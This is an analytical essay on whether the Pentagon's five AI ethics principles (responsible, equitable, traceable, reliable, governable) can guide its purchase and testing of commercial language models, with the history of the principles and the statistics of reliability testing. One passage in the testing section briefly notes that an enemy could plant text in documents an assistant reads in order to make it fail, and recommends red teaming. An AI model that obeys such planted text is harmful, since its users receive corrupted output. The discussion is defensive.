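# Whether Military AI Ethics Principles Transfer to General-Purpose Language Models

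## The five principles and the systems they are now applied to

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It adapted them from principles proposed in October 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. Nothing like ChatGPT was on sale at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the department now buys it and some of its competitors and offers them to about three million people. These products are general-purpose language models, which are programs trained on very large text collections that can attempt almost any task a user describes in words. Whether the 2020 principles can guide the people who buy, approve and use these models depends on the assumptions about AI systems behind each principle.

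President Trump gave the department a second name, the Department of War, by executive order in 2025. Vincent (2026) notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that an official change needs an act of Congress.

### What the principles require, and of whom

In plain terms the five come to this:

- Responsible: the department's people use judgment and care with AI, and they remain answerable for how they develop, field and use it.
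- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI systems.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has an explicit, well-defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within that use for the system's whole life.
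- Governable: each system does what its designers intended, with means to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

Dana Deasy, then the Department of Defense's chief information officer, said the five principles apply in both combat and noncombat situations, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. They therefore cover a program that sorts travel claims as well as a targeting aid.

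The principles place duties on the department and its personnel. They do not mention companies that sell AI to the department, so a vendor takes on such duties only if a contract creates them. Under the governability principle, the department "will design and engineer AI capabilities" to fulfill their intended functions, but when it buys a model, someone else has already done the designing and most of the engineering.

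### The vehicle detector

Software that marks vehicles in drone video does a task close to the one Project Maven, the department's best-known early AI program, began with in 2017. The software is built around a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories somebody chose beforehand. To build it, people draw boxes around the vehicles in many thousands of video frames. Training then adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its boxes match the ones people drew. Before the labelers can start, somebody has to decide what counts as a vehicle, including whether a towed trailer or a burnt-out truck does, so the task is defined before the system exists.

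From then on, the detector always takes in video and puts out a set of boxes, each with a confidence score. It can miss a vehicle or mark something that isn't a vehicle, and a tester with new footage can count both errors. Suppose the footage contains 1,000 vehicles, and the detector marks 930 of them along with 70 sheds and haystacks. It has found 93 percent of the vehicles, and 93 percent of its marks are correct. If all the footage shows desert, a commander learns little from these figures about how well the detector works in snow, but it is at least obvious what footage to collect next.

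### The staff assistant

A language model is trained differently. The developer breaks a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, so the penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. Nobody has to specify a task or label the text, since the text already contains the right answers. Predicting well across field manuals, news reports, computer code and letters requires grammar, many facts and a grasp of how each kind of document usually runs, and the model becomes able to summarize and draft as a by-product. The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions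 and to decline certain requests.

So the model has no task until a user types one in. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, to summarize a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report. Nobody had tuned the model for military work, yet it did well, and it could change the length and format of its summaries without losing the essential points. They also asked it which military documents would benefit from a summary. When they repeated the conversation on another day, its list also included after-action reviews and even virtual-reality simulations.

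Johansson and Riihonen consider this inconsistency a major concern for military use. Their trial was informal, the model is now several generations old, and they could not separate chance from changes made by the vendor. Some variation is inherent in the method, however. The model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software around it usually picks at random among the likely ones, so repeating a request can produce different text.

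The running example of such a system is a staff assistant, a purchased language model that an officer uses for any written task. In one day it summarizes intelligence reports, drafts a plan for moving a battalion's supplies, and writes a personnel evaluation. The summary may leave out the one report that contradicts the rest, the plan may send trucks over a bridge that cannot bear them, and the evaluation may describe two equally good officers in unequal terms. A tester could devise a measure for each of these failures, but the officer may bring a task tomorrow that nobody anticipated.

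The example is a composite, because secret intelligence belongs on a different network from routine paperwork, but it otherwise stays close to what the department advertises. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes a release saying that the department's version of ChatGPT supports "planning, policy, logistics and administration". The assistant is not always a single model. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that one official preferred Google's Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted colleagues to have the same choice. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that another official refuses to look at any product that the team has not run through AI at least once.

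A foundation model is a broadly trained model on which developers build many different applications, and general-purpose language models are the main kind in the department. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), described two ways staff were getting access to recent generative models. One was a general workspace run by the Army, where people could use the models for any task they chose. The other was through existing data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that began with drone video. The same product line therefore now includes both vehicle detection and language models.

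An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. A user gives it a goal. The model outputs a step, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs the next one. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the loop hits a limit. In a chat window, a person reads the model's text and decides what to do about it, whereas an agent may act before anyone reads its output.

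It is unclear how many agents in this sense the department has. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May 2026, gives a figure of "hundreds of thousands" in five months. Four months later, an official with access to the same platform told Vincent, "I can't build agents", and complained that the platform had no API, the interface through which other software could call the model. Both statements can be true if most of the agents counted are simpler, such as a saved set of instructions and files used through a chat window. That seems the most likely explanation, though the department has not published a definition with its count.

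The department usually buys access to these models, while the vendor trains them and keeps their parameters. The models run on cloud servers approved for government data, and the department's users send them requests and receive text back. Johansson and Riihonen call this arrangement "commercially off the cloud", by analogy with off-the-shelf goods. By the time the department signs, the vendor has already chosen the training text and decided which requests the model should decline. The vendor can later release a new version, and the department can change vendors, so the model may change while the screen an officer uses stays the same. The department has already changed vendors on a large scale. After a dispute over contract terms, it began moving classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, and on September 10, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and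 engineering, told reporters that this transition was about 90 percent complete.

### How far the models have spread

The large purchases began on July 14, 2025, when CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows". Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, so the department may have spent less.

General access followed on December 9, 2025, when the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its military personnel, civilians and contractors can choose among commercial models. Gemini was the only model at launch and was approved for sensitive information below the secret level, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". ChatGPT and xAI's Grok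 joined the site on August 31, 2026.

GenAI.mil had more than 800,000 users after its first month, according to an official cited in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and almost 1.7 million by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The latest official figures conflict. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the site (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so one of the two figures must be out of date or measure something else. Mazol's is more likely to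 be out of date, since it barely differs from the July total and two popular products had arrived in between.

On either figure, more than half the workforce has tried the models, but far fewer people use them habitually. Mazol said about half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day". Michael had claimed in June that 1.5 million were using AI daily, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but that number fits between the spring and July totals, so he was probably counting everyone who had ever used the site.

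The models have also moved onto classified networks. In May 2026 the department announced agreements for this with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), the agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks. The Maven Smart System already included commercial models by then. Mazol said in September that the department would put more of them on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, its most closely held projects.

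At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called for choosing models more deliberately, so that they are "fit for purpose" and the right size and scope for the work. This resembles the wording of the reliable principle, but Stanley's reason was a shortage of computing capacity.

Hegseth set out the policy behind this expansion in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum issued on January 9. He ordered the department to give all three million personnel access to leading models at every classification level, make the newest ones available within 30 days of their public release, and bring all its existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

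### What it would take for a principle to transfer

The department can keep using the five adjectives when it buys a language model, and an official can call almost any system reliable or governable. A stricter standard is whether a principle guides anyone, meaning that a person choosing between two actions, such as approving a system or sending it back, can work out from the principle and the available facts which one complies. That person might be a contracting officer, a tester or the officer using the system, and a principle may guide one of them but not another.

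The vehicle detector serves as the control. If a principle gives no guidance even for the detector, the problem is the principle's vagueness, not something specific to language models. If it does give guidance, some feature of the detector makes that possible. For the reliable principle, that feature is a use that can be stated in a single sentence, which a tester can work from, whereas a truthful statement of the staff assistant's use would be "any written task". The other four principles depend on different features, some of which a purchased model may share. The test for each principle is therefore what must be true of a system for the principle to guide anyone, and whether that is true of a purchased language model.

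## How the Defense Innovation Board wrote the principles

### Project Maven and the Google protest

The five principles grew out of a dispute over drone video. On April 26, 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the team that became known as Project Maven. In the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he ordered the team to reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would work in 90-day sprints to deliver software that detected objects in the video, classified them and alerted an analyst.

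Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, explained the method a few months later. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the software would start with 38 classes of objects. Government analysts and engineers were cleaning the data, work that Cukor considered "inherently governmental", and a contractor provided services that let them label it. Vendors would then compete to supply algorithms for the department's data. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. He added that there was no "black box" that would deliver the AI system the government needed, "at least not now". A purchased language model comes close to such a black box because it arrives already trained.

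Google was one of Maven's vendors, and many of its employees learned of the contract from the press. Fortune (2018) credits the news site Gizmodo with revealing it in March 2018. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest by April 4. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, the count later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned.

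Trope reprints much of the letter in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Diane Greene, a Google executive, had assured the staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that the military could easily use the technology to assist in those tasks once Google had delivered it. They asked the company to cancel the project and commit to never building "warfare technology". Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, though it kept working for the military in other areas, such as spotting corrosion on Navy ships. Eight years later, Google signed a new AI contract with the department. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judges that the employees have little leverage this time.

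### From the request to the adopted text

In July 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. Klare writes that the request came from Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and resulted from the protest. The department's leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance from them, and also faced public pressure for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Klare worked with the Arms Control Association and took part in the board's consultations, so he was not a neutral observer, but other accounts support him. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) lists reassuring the public, "including potential partners in Silicon Valley", among the purposes of the board's report. The board itself wrote of repairing the department's ties with universities and companies, which had weakened over thirty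 years. The board also had a legal reason for its work, since Congress had told the department to develop ethical policies for AI.

The board's chair, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gave the work to the board's science and technology subcommittee. A working group from about 25 defense organizations and some allied governments met monthly to help.

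The supporting document of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* records the consultations in detail. Experts first met at Harvard on January 22, 2019. The board cancelled a public session planned there because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice. At Carnegie Mellon University, the experts met on March 13 and the public spoke on March 14. At Stanford, the public spoke on April 25 and the experts met on April 26, in two groups because so many wanted to attend. VentureBeat (2019) counted about two dozen public comments at Stanford, from professors, military contractors, veterans and groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

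The experts included Yann LeCun of Facebook, an arms adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a retired four-star general and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, then its policy director, also took part. Both later co-founded Anthropic, whose models the department is now replacing after the dispute over contract terms. The published list of participants does not show what anyone argued, and the board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result. The only visible trace of Amodei is a footnote citing a 2016 AI safety paper he co-wrote.

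OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, in February 2019, between the Harvard and Carnegie Mellon sessions. The 2019 proposal does not mention language models.

Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board for this project, wrote the supporting document with members of the subcommittee. Its footnotes cite two papers she wrote or co-wrote for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian executives then "cross-examined" the draft principles, looking for operational problems they might cause, and the board refined its recommendations in response. The shorter main text of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* also describes a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise, where the board tested the principles on policy scenarios and on current intelligence about how armed forces might use AI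 in warfare. One of these two events may have been the cross-examination.

The Defense Innovation Board voted on the principles at a meeting at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. According to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the principles were allotted half an hour and were one of six items the members voted on that morning. Five of the twelve members had dialed in, and technical difficulties hampered the discussion, most of which was about the "off switch question". Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, warned that AI systems can evolve behavior that is "very difficult for the designer to predict", as CSET, a research center at Georgetown, reported. The members amended the clause on shutting systems down and approved all five principles unanimously.

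The department announced on February 24, 2020, that it had adopted the principles in revised wording. Officials said the department would not field systems that failed to meet them, but they had not yet worked out how to apply the principles. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted "non-obligatory language in contracts" asking companies how they would abide by the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said.

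### What the board reasoned from

The board based its principle on human involvement on Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The board kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment, dropped the reference to force, and applied the phrase to the development, deployment, use and outcomes of every AI system in the department.

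The Defense Innovation Board based its account of responsibility on the law of war. The law's rules on attacks bind people, not weapons, and most of those rules do not depend on a particular technology. The Board reasoned that a commander may rely on AI much as a commander planning a long-distance attack may rely on aerial reconnaissance. The commander still has the duty to decide in good faith on the information available at the time. This reasoning suits a decision-support system well. However, the Board acknowledges in a footnote to the main text that the law of war does not cover every situation in which the department might use AI, and a personnel evaluation is plainly outside it.

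The board took a broader idea of autonomy from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, another advisory panel. In that study, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an entity that may act "within specific boundaries". The Defense Science Board also wanted a new approach to test and evaluation that would cover a system's whole life, and the reliable principle contains the same requirement.

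The board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships as proof that the department can handle dangerous technology. The ships had covered more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life. The board said it was pointing to the culture of safety and precision behind that record, not arguing for AI in the nuclear enterprise. But the Navy oversees the design of its reactors, trains the crews who run them and decides when to shut one down. Its record is good evidence of what the department can do with a machine it controls from design to disposal, but weak evidence of how it would handle a product that another organization designs and keeps changing.

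### A definition with a task in it

Congress had offered five working definitions of AI, and the Defense Innovation Board found problems with all of them. Several measured AI against human abilities, which would fit badly with systems that use sonar or outperform people. One treated AI and autonomy as nearly the same thing. The board instead defined AI as a variety of information-processing techniques "used to perform a goal-oriented task", together with the means to reason in pursuit of that task. It preferred this wording because it matched what the Defense Department had called AI for 40 years, including expert systems, which apply hand-written rules.

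The definition covers a broad range of techniques, and a language model certainly falls under it. Each request an officer makes of the staff assistant is a goal-oriented task, and the model processes information to perform it. But a system can meet the definition one request at a time, without having a fixed task. A program manager can write down the vehicle detector's one task before anyone buys the system, whereas the staff assistant gets a new task with each request.

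The board also insisted that AI "is not the same thing as autonomy". It gave the example of Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two radar-hunting drones that the Air Force cancelled in the 1980s, which contained no AI but would have counted as autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Its other example was Sea Hunter, an unarmed Navy vessel that can carry AI and sail by itself but does not need the senior review that the directive requires for autonomous weapons.

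Because of this separation, the principles apply to the staff assistant even when it only drafts text for an officer to read. They would also apply to an agent, but the board expected that case to be harder. It warned that as the department built AI into autonomous systems, armed or not, the ethical and technical distinctions between the two might "begin to blur".

### Were the principles written for targeting?

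Some early readers took the principles to be about weapons. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* treats them as "principles for AI weapons systems" and identifies the board's chief concern as a weapon that might not perform as intended. Much in the record supports this reading, including the use of Directive 3000.09, the long appendix on the law of war, the intelligence about AI in warfare and the references to "escalatory" behavior. If the reading were right, there would be little reason to apply the principles to an office chatbot.

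When the Defense Innovation Board wrote that an ethics foundation was "meant to guide the development and deployment of weapons", along with the use of lethal force, it was describing the Defense Department's existing framework rather than the principles it was proposing. The board said that non-combat work had no formal ethics framework and relied on the department's general values, such as duty, integrity and honor. Non-combat work included intelligence, logistics, maintenance, personnel training and administrative applications, which cover much of what the department now advertises its chatbots for.

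The board wrote the principles for both combat and non-combat work, as the department had asked. It thought that most systems combining AI and autonomy would probably "have nothing to do with the application of lethal force". Its examples of uses for AI include improving batteries, predicting kidney disease in veterans and managing fraud in the supply chain. It expected the equitable principle to matter more outside combat, where a biased promotion system could harm the department's own people. The claim that the framework was built for targeting is therefore wrong about its intended scope.

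According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), board members explained that the principles address only new questions that existing rules may not cover. This approach is sensible for a targeting aid, because the law of war, the rules of engagement and legal reviews of weapons already constrain the people involved. An officer who uses a language model as a staff assistant to compare two subordinates still has to obey employment, privacy and records rules. But by the board's own account, there is no comparable ethics framework for that use, so the five principles have to provide more of the ethical guidance.

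The board's non-combat examples cover a wide range of uses, but each system, like the vehicle detector, has only one purpose. One program predicts kidney disease, and another ranks candidates for promotion. This focus on single-purpose systems seems a more serious obstacle to transferring the principles to general-purpose language models than any preoccupation with weapons.

### What the board foresaw and what it set aside

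At the October meeting, a member of the public asked, "What makes AI different?" The board members had already voted, and the rules did not allow them to reply. The supporting document does address the question, with lists of what is new about AI, what is not, and what sets the department apart from other organizations that had written AI principles.

Much of the Defense Innovation Board's list of differences has held up well. The board observed that innovation in computing now came from the private sector, and that for the first time in recent history neither the department nor its traditional contractors controlled the technology or had favorable access to it. Companies held the data, talent and intellectual property, and were building for business customers. The board also wrote that AI could be "quickly and cheaply deployed across a wide range of tasks". It expected AI to replace as well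 as augment human judgment in personnel decisions and logistics planning, and warned that the systems might make mistakes no person would make, such as taking a turtle for a rifle.

The board was more candid about the limits of testing than its "reliable" principle might suggest. When several AI systems interact, it wrote, adequate testing "may in fact be impossible", because nobody can test, model or simulate so many possible states. A similar difficulty arises within a single language model that accepts any text as input. The board also worried about "off-label use", meaning use of a system for something other than its intended purpose, and proposed keeping records of who used a system and why. It expected such use to matter more as developers got better at transfer learning, the adaptation of a model trained for one task to another. The board was perceptive about where the field was going,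 but its proposed remedy still depends on a system having a stated purpose.

The board's list of what is not different about AI begins with "general-purpose technology". The board compared AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer because people can apply it in many ways across society. This was a reasonable description of the field as a whole in 2019. An inspector can approve an electric drill and a heart monitor separately, without approving electricity for all purposes, and the board could treat AI the same way as long as each application was a separate system. But a purchased language model is itself general-purpose, and the department has to approve the model.

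The board paid little attention to commercial products. In explaining how the department differs from a company, it wrote that the department might use off-the-shelf products for some tasks, such as "back office use", or modify commercial products for its own purposes. An appendix gives an overview of how the department acquires and tests systems, but it omits off-the-shelf items, because different rules govern them, and the requirements for internal-use software. The staff assistant is an off-the-shelf item and arguably internal-use software, so the board's fullest account of how testing fits into a purchase does not cover it.

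The same appendix, however, includes an assessment of the state of AI testing that the board requested from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government. MITRE named two technologies that the department and others were studying extensively: object classification, as in Project Maven, and "AI assistants" that give troops information and recommendations. It advised the department to further develop its methods for testing systems that do not classify things, such as AI assistants. The assistants of 2019 were far more limited than today's, but MITRE had noticed that testing one differs from scoring a classifier.

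### The critics and the board's answers

During the public consultation, some critics argued that governments should ban autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. The Defense Innovation Board responded in its appendix on the law of war that existing rules apply to new technologies and that the people who use a weapon remain bound by them. This answers the charge that autonomous weapons would operate outside the law, but not the objection that some decisions should never be delegated to a machine.

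According to Klare, the Arms Control Association wanted human control over all weapons and automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that lost contact with its operators. The board's final text calls for human or automated deactivation of systems that show unintended behavior, but it has no separate rule for lost contact. Klare saw the outcome as a middle course that opened the way for wider military use of AI while trying to reassure skeptics. His view is largely consistent with the board's statement that it did not intend the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

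Another doubt was whether such principles would change anything. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) welcomed the board's principles as a milestone but identified adoption and implementation as the real challenge. The board itself cited a study by researchers in Zurich who had compared many sets of AI principles and found broad agreement on the headings but substantial disagreement about what each one meant. It acknowledged that this left open the possibility of "terminological bandwagoning" or mere self-interest. In response, it made twelve recommendations, including a senior steering committee, better testing methods and a ranking of AI uses by risk. These would make the principles somewhat more specific, but they leave most of that work to whoever carries them out.

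### Five working assumptions

The 2019 proposal depends on five assumptions about AI systems and the people around them. The board stated some outright and left others implicit in its examples. The assumptions do not match the five principles one for one. The equitable principle, for instance, depends on both a known task and some knowledge of the training data.

1. Each system has a bounded task. The board's definition of AI includes a task, and the reliable principle calls for an "explicit, well-defined domain of use". The board also wanted people to be able to govern a system when it moves outside its domain, which requires someone to know where the domain ends.

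2. The department has access to how the system was made. The board wanted design methods, design documents and data sources to reach the appropriate people in the department during development. Project Maven could meet much of this demand easily, because the department's own staff had prepared the data.

3. A trained operator understands the system. The board compared responsible use to informed consent: a commander's decision to use a system must be voluntary, intentional and informed. Commanders, operators and legal advisers therefore need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. This is a realistic demand to make of a unit of video analysts, and a much larger one to make of three million people.

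4. The system has an owner able to stop it. Whether a person or an automatic mechanism shuts a system down, the governable principle presupposes that the department can reach the deployed system and disable it. The members' long discussion of the off switch was about whether a person could act quickly enough, and whose switch it would be does not seem to have troubled them.

5. The department sets the limits on use. The board suggested caps on the force a system may apply, layers of authorization for some operations, and logs of who used a system and for what. The department would impose all of these on itself. The board hoped for clearer communication with vendors but gave them no part in deciding what the department may do with their products, even though Google's employees had started the whole affair by asking their company to decide exactly that.

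## Reliable: testing within a defined use

The reliable principle depends on the Defense Innovation Board's assumption that each system has a bounded task. In its 2019 proposal, the board recommended that every AI system have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and that the Department of Defense test and assure the system's safety, security and robustness within that domain across its whole life cycle. The adopted text, published in the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, replaces "domain of use" with "uses" and "robustness" with "effectiveness". It also replaces "should" with "will", which turned the recommendation into a commitment.

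The department did not explain these changes in its announcement, but the 2020 wording seems to demand slightly less of testers. A domain of use includes both tasks and the conditions under which a system performs them, such as terrain or weather, but a bare list of tasks might satisfy the 2020 wording. Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs differ from the expected ones. A system can be effective on ordinary inputs without being robust. The 2020 wording also suits a general product a little better, because the department could approve one language model for a dozen listed uses, though "any written task" is not a well-defined use under either wording.

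### How a test supports an approval

Test and evaluation is the military process of measuring a system against its requirements before and after it enters service. Within this process, the board distinguished verification, which checks a system against its written specification, from validation, which tests in the most realistic setting possible whether the system meets the user's actual need.

Testing the vehicle detector starts with a requirement, such as finding at least 90 percent of vehicles in daylight drone video. The office buying it then defines the domain of use by specifying the cameras, altitudes, terrain and weather. Testers collect footage from across that domain, mark the vehicles by hand, and keep the footage from the developers so that the detector cannot train on it. They then run the detector on the footage and count its errors. If it misses 70 of 1,000 vehicles, its miss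 rate is 7 percent, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The sampling error is larger if the same truck appears in fifty consecutive frames, because those frames are not independent trials. An official compares the result with the requirement and approves the detector for that domain. The testers repeat the work when the developer retrains the detector or the unit using it moves somewhere snowy.

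The detector's measured error rate is useful because the test footage resembles what the detector will see in service. Testers can judge that resemblance because someone defined the domain beforehand, but nobody has done so for the staff assistant. Testers cannot verify anything without a specification, and "helps officers with their writing" does not define which outputs pass and which fail.

The Defense Innovation Board itself considered traditional testing "insufficient" for some machine-learning systems, partly because defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult". These include systems that are probabilistic, that can respond differently to the same input, or that keep learning in service. A purchased language model fits most of that description. Its parameters usually stay fixed between versions, but the board thought that even frozen systems needed new testing methods. It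 also warned that there may be no known right answer against which to check a decision aid's predictions. A draft supply plan has the same problem, because a unit will carry out one plan and never learn how the others would have gone.

The board's worry about too many possible states to test applies to language models. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible requests of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones for anyone to test. The board responded by calling for research, more simulation, and careful records of the assumptions behind each system, but it kept the requirement for a well-defined domain.

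### Counting the trials

Testers do not need to try every input. They can sample, and statistics tells them how large the sample must be. Suppose the department tests the assistant on one use at a time. A trial is one request typical of that use, and an expert marks the output as acceptable or failed. If the assistant fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Once that chance has dropped to α or less, a tester who has seen no failures can say, with confidence 1 − α, that the true failure rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)^n ≤ α for n gives:

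n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

To show a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the tester divides ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005) and gets 298.1, so the assistant must complete 299 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials. Even an assistant with a true failure rate of half a percent would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

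Showing that a failure rate is below p takes roughly 3 divided by p trials. A limit of 10 percent takes 29 trials, and a limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The method is impractical for very dangerous functions, since a limit of one failure in a billion would take about three billion trials. The MITRE Corporation's assessment in the 2019 proposal cites Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on this subject, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

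Testing the staff assistant in 200 separate uses, at 299 trials each, takes 59,800 trials. If the assistant failed on exactly 1 percent of requests in every use, about ten of the 200 uses would still pass by chance. To be 95 percent confident that all 200 limits hold together, a tester can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally among the uses. Each use then has an error allowance (α) of 0.00025 and needs 826 trials, for a total of 165,200.

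These figures apply to one version of one model. A new version has different parameters, so strictly speaking the count starts again. GenAI.mil now offers models from three vendors, and each would need its own count.

Still, the work of judging the trials would not by itself rule out testing the staff assistant. If an expert needs 20 minutes to judge one output, 59,800 trials take about 20,000 hours, or a month's work for 125 people. The stricter total would take about 345 people a month. An organization with three million people could assign that many if it considered the answer important enough, and software could grade some of the outputs.

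### The unknown mix of tasks

More seriously, the formula holds only if the trials are independent random draws from the requests officers will make. With an open prompt box, testers have no fixed population of requests to draw from. They can write 299 sensible requests for a summary, but the result then describes only the requests they thought of.

An assistant's overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on how often it fails at each one. If a share wᵢ of all requests belongs to task i, and the assistant fails on a fraction pᵢ of them, the overall rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all tasks. For an assistant that fails on 0.5 percent of summaries and 10 percent of supply plans, a test set with nine summaries for every plan gives an overall failure rate of 1.45 percent. If officers ask for equal numbers of each, the rate in service is 5.25 percent, even though the model has not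 changed. Testers know neither wᵢ nor pᵢ for a task they did not anticipate.

The mix of requests also shifts over time. People try harder tasks as they gain confidence and as models improve, so a new version can change the requests as well as the answers. At this scale, a small error in the estimate matters. Graham's figure of more than 2 million users in one week implies at least 20,000 failures that week if each person made one request and the model failed on 1 percent of them.

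Random sampling is also a poor guide to what an enemy could do. Someone who can plant text in a document the assistant will read can search for wording that makes the assistant fail, so a failure that is rare among ordinary requests may be easy to produce on purpose. An enemy can likewise fool the vehicle detector by painting or covering a truck. Testers of both systems therefore need "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, though this can only reveal weaknesses and does not yield a failure rate.

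### Sampling real use and narrowing the task

A defender of the principle can reasonably reply that the department need not guess the mix of tasks, because it can test on a random sample of logged requests, which will reflect the actual mix. Staff reach the models through a central website, so the department is well placed to keep such logs, and the board had already recommended recording who used a system and for what. The department could also test a new model on the previous month's requests before releasing it.

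However, the first log comes from people already relying on the system. MITRE noted in its assessment that companies routinely test new models on live users, and warned that doing so would expose troops to unnecessary risk. A reviewer also needs the source documents and enough expertise to judge each answer. A random sample consists mostly of routine requests. If one request in 10,000 bears on a decision that could kill someone, a random sample of 299 has about a 3 percent chance of including one. The department could sample dangerous requests more heavily, but someone would first have to define and find them, which means defining at least some of the uses.

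Testers could instead test broad classes of task, such as summarizing, translating and drafting orders. If ten classes cover the assistant's work, the total falls to 2,990 trials, or 5,280 for all ten limits to hold together. Each limit then applies to the average request in its class. An assistant that summarizes two-page memos almost perfectly but 300-page reports badly could still pass the summarizing test if the test set contained mostly memos. The approach works to the extent that the tasks in a class are alike, which testers have to establish by experiment.

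The department can also build narrower products on top of the model. Vincent reports, citing a person familiar with OpenAI's work, that staff can use the military version of ChatGPT to set up repeatable workflows such as filling out travel forms. A travel-form tool has a clear use, its correct output is usually known, and past travel claims provide realistic test cases. Testers can therefore apply the reliable principle to it almost as well as to the vehicle detector, even though the underlying model is general. But the same employee can also use the ordinary chat window to ask for a supply plan, and approval of the travel tool provides no evidence about how well the model does that.

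Officials have set one outer limit on GenAI.mil. According to Nextgov, Pentagon and OpenAI officials said in background talks that they do not want to use the site's models for combat. This lowers the stakes, and the 2019 proposal calls for less testing when the stakes are lower. Requiring 299 trials for a task such as helping with a newsletter would be unreasonable. The board thought that where no life, well-being or property was at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required".

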